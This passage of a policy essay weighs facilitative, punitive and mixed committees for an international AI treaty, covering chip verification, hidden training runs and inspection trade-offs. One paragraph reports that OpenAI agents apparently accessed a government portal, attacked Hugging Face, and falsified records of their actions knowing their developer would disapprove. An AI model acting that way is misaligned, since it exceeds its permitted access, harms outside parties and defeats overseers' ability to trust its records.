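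Anthropic knew what its promise required and had the staff to carry it out, so neither unclear wording nor lack of capacity explains the change. The cause seems to be the one expected under the enforcement view, that restraint is too great a disadvantage when rivals do not share it. Because the company changed its promise openly, there was no breach to investigate. A state could likewise withdraw lawfully from a treaty, as Canada did from Kyoto. However, the new condition suggests that Anthropic might accept a pause that bound its competitors, and a treaty could provide one.

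OpenAI's record in 2026 offers more evidence about candour. In June one of its agents gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and about six weeks later. That is much longer than the 72 hours European data protection law generally gives a company to report a serious leak of personal data. The delay does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because a company may need some of that time to work out what happened.

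It also took OpenAI between one and three months to discover the access. The attack on Hugging Face shows why discovery can be slow. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its August technical report. Trager writes that the agents knew OpenAI would disapprove and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. Even a very rich developer can lack the capacity to comply, and a threat of penalties cannot make it report something it does not know about. Common standards for monitoring agents and keeping secure records might help, and a facilitative committee could promote them.

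The competitive motive probably applies to states too, and may be stronger, because a state that falls behind may fear for its security as well as its income. A company also answers to a government. Besides its order to Anthropic in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. No one has similar authority over the United States. But a state can withstand a delay that might ruin a company, since it does not depend on investors who could leave for a competitor.

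Governments are likely to be less candid than companies. A military laboratory has no customers to ask questions, and staff who resign and talk to journalists, as company employees do, may go to prison for revealing secrets. OpenAI's delay is therefore probably closer to the best case than the worst for what a treaty could expect from a secret government project.

### Who would notice a breach?

Breaches of different treaties come to light in different ways. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) attributes this to whether the victims of a breach can easily tell that someone has harmed them and who did it, and whether their own government wants to protect them.

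| | Victims can easily tell | Victims cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Trade: companies notice and their governments complain | Nuclear weapons: a treaty body sends inspectors |
| **Their government has little or no wish to protect them** | Human rights: victims and campaign groups speak out | Environment: campaign groups do most of the detecting |

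An exporter that loses a market to an illegal quota notices immediately and complains to its government, so the World Trade Organization needs no inspectors. Nobody feels any effect when a neighbouring country secretly enriches uranium, but governments badly want to know, so they pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to look. Under human rights treaties, the state itself is usually the offender. After Japan sent the UN's human rights committee a vague first report in 1980, twelve Japanese groups obtained its second report in advance and published their own. Under environmental treaties, governments want to protect their citizens from foreign pollution but also want to spare their own industries the cost of compliance.

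AI commitments belong in different parts of this table. An incident that damages an outside company resembles a trade dispute, because the victim has a strong reason to complain. But in Dai's account, victims must be able to identify the source as well as the harm, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A committee for incident reports could still draw on victims' complaints without needing penalties, by letting companies and individuals submit cases directly, as the Aarhus Convention does.

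A hidden training run belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons, because outsiders feel no effects until somebody uses the model, and rival governments have a strong interest in finding it. On Dai's argument, this calls for a treaty body with inspectors, the most expensive and intrusive arrangement in the table. A committee that relies on governments' own reports would be badly placed to find a hidden run.

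Governments may not support inspectors as firmly as the comparison suggests, because each also wants to protect its own companies' secrets. Dai warns against copying nuclear inspections into treaties whose members lack the same interest in inspection. Her theory explains which monitoring arrangements states create, but she does not claim that they catch every breach.

Where neither victims nor inspectors can see a breach, employees may be the best source of information. Scher (2026), who was also lead author on the MIRI draft, suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* paying whistleblowers, and would consider offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A purely facilitative treaty would collect no penalties, so it would need another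 way to fund such payments.

### What inspectors can check today

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They thought secure devices that report a chip's location were at least two years away, and most of the other methods they examined also needed years of research. They assumed the leading governments would strongly support verification, which is far from assured at present.

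Finding out what the chips in a known data centre are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust and compare the results, but no such facility exists yet. Another idea is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but not train a large model together. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would provide evidence of how a known cluster is used, but it does not address undeclared chips.

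Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden chips are where verification is most likely to fail. They measure a site's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually recognise. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

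The compute threshold determines how much these limits matter. The table below shows how long a hidden site would take to reach two of the proposed thresholds if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| Chips at the site | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost certainly not from outside | 290 days | 790 years |
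| 1,000 | With difficulty | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it well | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, though concealment is possible | 7 hours | 290 days |

A cheating state would need a huge site to exceed a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, and others would have a good chance of finding it. It could exceed 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft, at a site that satellites could easily miss. A lower threshold stops more of the dangerous models but is much easier to break in secret. Better training methods will also reduce the computation that a given capability requires, so states may have to keep lowering the threshold towards levels they cannot verify.

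Counting chips from the factory onwards avoids part of this problem, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the memory they need. The chips that already exist are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, still ten times the number at the largest site in the table. They also caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

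A pause would be even harder to verify, because it would have to cover research as well as large training runs. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. He guesses that outlawing the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Inspectors could also demand access at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, but no party has ever requested one.

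Inspection also reveals things that governments want to keep secret. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. AI data centres pose a similar problem because the same chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Removing penalties would not solve this, since governments would still worry about what the inspectors might learn.

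### Twenty months in AI

The Paris committee named its first countries about 20 months after they had missed the deadline. AI could change a great deal in that time. One common measure of AI systems' abilities is the length of the tasks they can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double five times in 20 months, so if the best systems could complete one-hour tasks at the deadline, they could complete 32-hour tasks by the time the committee named anyone.

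This is an illustration, not a forecast. Fist, Khan and colleagues give slower doubling times in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*: seven months for software engineering and five for cybersecurity, which would produce increases of about 7 and 16 times over the same period. METR, the organisation behind the best-known measurements, counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is not good enough for much real work. In May 2026 METR also said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the 32-hour figure is beyond what it can measure well. The danger a system poses also may not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can work on.

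Even at the slowest of these rates, if a committee took 20 months over a case, the model involved could be obsolete before the case ended. The rules would also become outdated. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for states to review their compute threshold at least once a year. At four months per doubling, the length of tasks would grow eightfold between annual meetings. Other researchers recommend reviewing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is much faster than most treaty conferences work.

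### A poor country that sends no reports

Suppose an AI treaty requires every party to report serious incidents once a year. A poor country has a few officials who work on AI and no system for collecting information. Its banks and hospitals use models that foreign companies developed. The country misses the deadline and does not explain why.

A facilitative committee would write to the government, learn that nobody there knew how to do the work, and offer a standard form and some training. If it had money, it could also pay for a small reporting office or let several countries share one. This would probably be enough, though the Paris committee's experience suggests that some governments would take a year or more. The delay would do little harm, because the most dangerous incidents are likely to happen in countries with advanced developers.

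A punitive committee might cut off a country's access to AI services for failing to report incidents. That would harm the country's banks and hospitals without helping its government collect reports. The easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to report that there had been no incidents, which the committee would find difficult to disprove. The committee would then record full compliance without learning what incidents had occurred.

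A mixed committee would start with the same help and might threaten a penalty if the government refused that help. The threat would discourage governments from using poverty as an excuse, but most governments would never reach that stage. For this country, a good budget would matter more than the power to punish.

### A leading state that hides a training run

Now suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a leading state secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations at a site with 50,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, the run takes 58 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site of this size.

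A facilitative committee would probably not know about the site, because the state's reports would not mention it. If a rival's intelligence agency found it halfway through, the committee could ask for an explanation. The state might deny that the site existed, or say that it ran several smaller projects, each below the limit. The Soviet Union used a similar excuse to defend the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, and this state would need only one more month to finish.

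The committee could still help if the breach was a mistake. A company might have misread the rule for adding up related training runs, and its government might be glad to correct the error.

A punitive treaty would give the state more to lose, for instance by restricting its imports of chips. But penalties also depend on detection. If others had a 30% chance of finding the site, the penalty would have to be more than three times what the state hoped to gain in order to deter it. A state that makes its own chips might not suffer much from a trade ban, and the United States or China could probably block any penalty that needed its consent. Punishment would also come too late to remove the model, because a state that agreed to delete it could keep a copy on a few hard drives.

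A mixed treaty would handle this case best, provided that each step had a short deadline. The state might have two days to answer and a week to admit inspectors, after which restrictions that all parties had agreed in advance would begin automatically. These deadlines would give an honest government time to clear up a mistake without punishment, while preventing a dishonest one from using talks to delay the restrictions by a month. The treaty would still fail if nobody found the site or if the state thought the model was worth the restrictions.

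### Faster committees and shared fears

Supporters of facilitation could object that the Paris committee is a poor model because it never had a reason to hurry. States could make a committee faster without adding penalties by giving it permanent staff, letting it open cases itself and requiring it to publish its findings within days. The MIRI draft sets similarly short deadlines for an accused state to respond. A fast committee would be much better at dealing with late reports, missing test results and honest mistakes. But it would also be more likely to accuse a state wrongly, and working faster would not help it find undetected sites.

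Another reply is that the leading states may not want to cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, penalties matter less, but each side still has to believe that the other is holding back.

A small example shows how much trust mutual restraint requires. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows: both sides hold back (5), it races while its rival holds back (4), both race (1), and it holds back while its rival races (0). If *p* is the probability that its rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 5*p* and that of racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than one half. Two governments that both want mutual restraint could therefore end up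 racing if each is only 40% confident that the other will hold back.

In this situation, information can bring about cooperation, as penalties do in the prisoner's dilemma. A committee that collected declarations and published what inspectors found could raise each side's confidence above one half without threatening anyone. This is probably the best hope for a facilitative committee between great powers. It requires reliable verification, and both governments must see the danger in the same way. Trager thinks both currently seem to believe they must beat the other.

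A more modest agreement might still be possible. War on the Rocks examines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and allow them to be monitored, but would not have to limit them. Each would get some warning of what the other was building, which could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last. A facilitative committee could deal with late or confusing declarations.

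But War on the Rocks accepts that a state expecting a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join even this agreement, because warning would help its rivals catch up. If such a state had already joined, there might be no penalty large enough to stop it from cheating. Punitive and mixed treaties face this problem as much as facilitative ones do. It is also a reason to negotiate early, because a government that is unsure whether it will lead has more use for a warning than one that expects to win.
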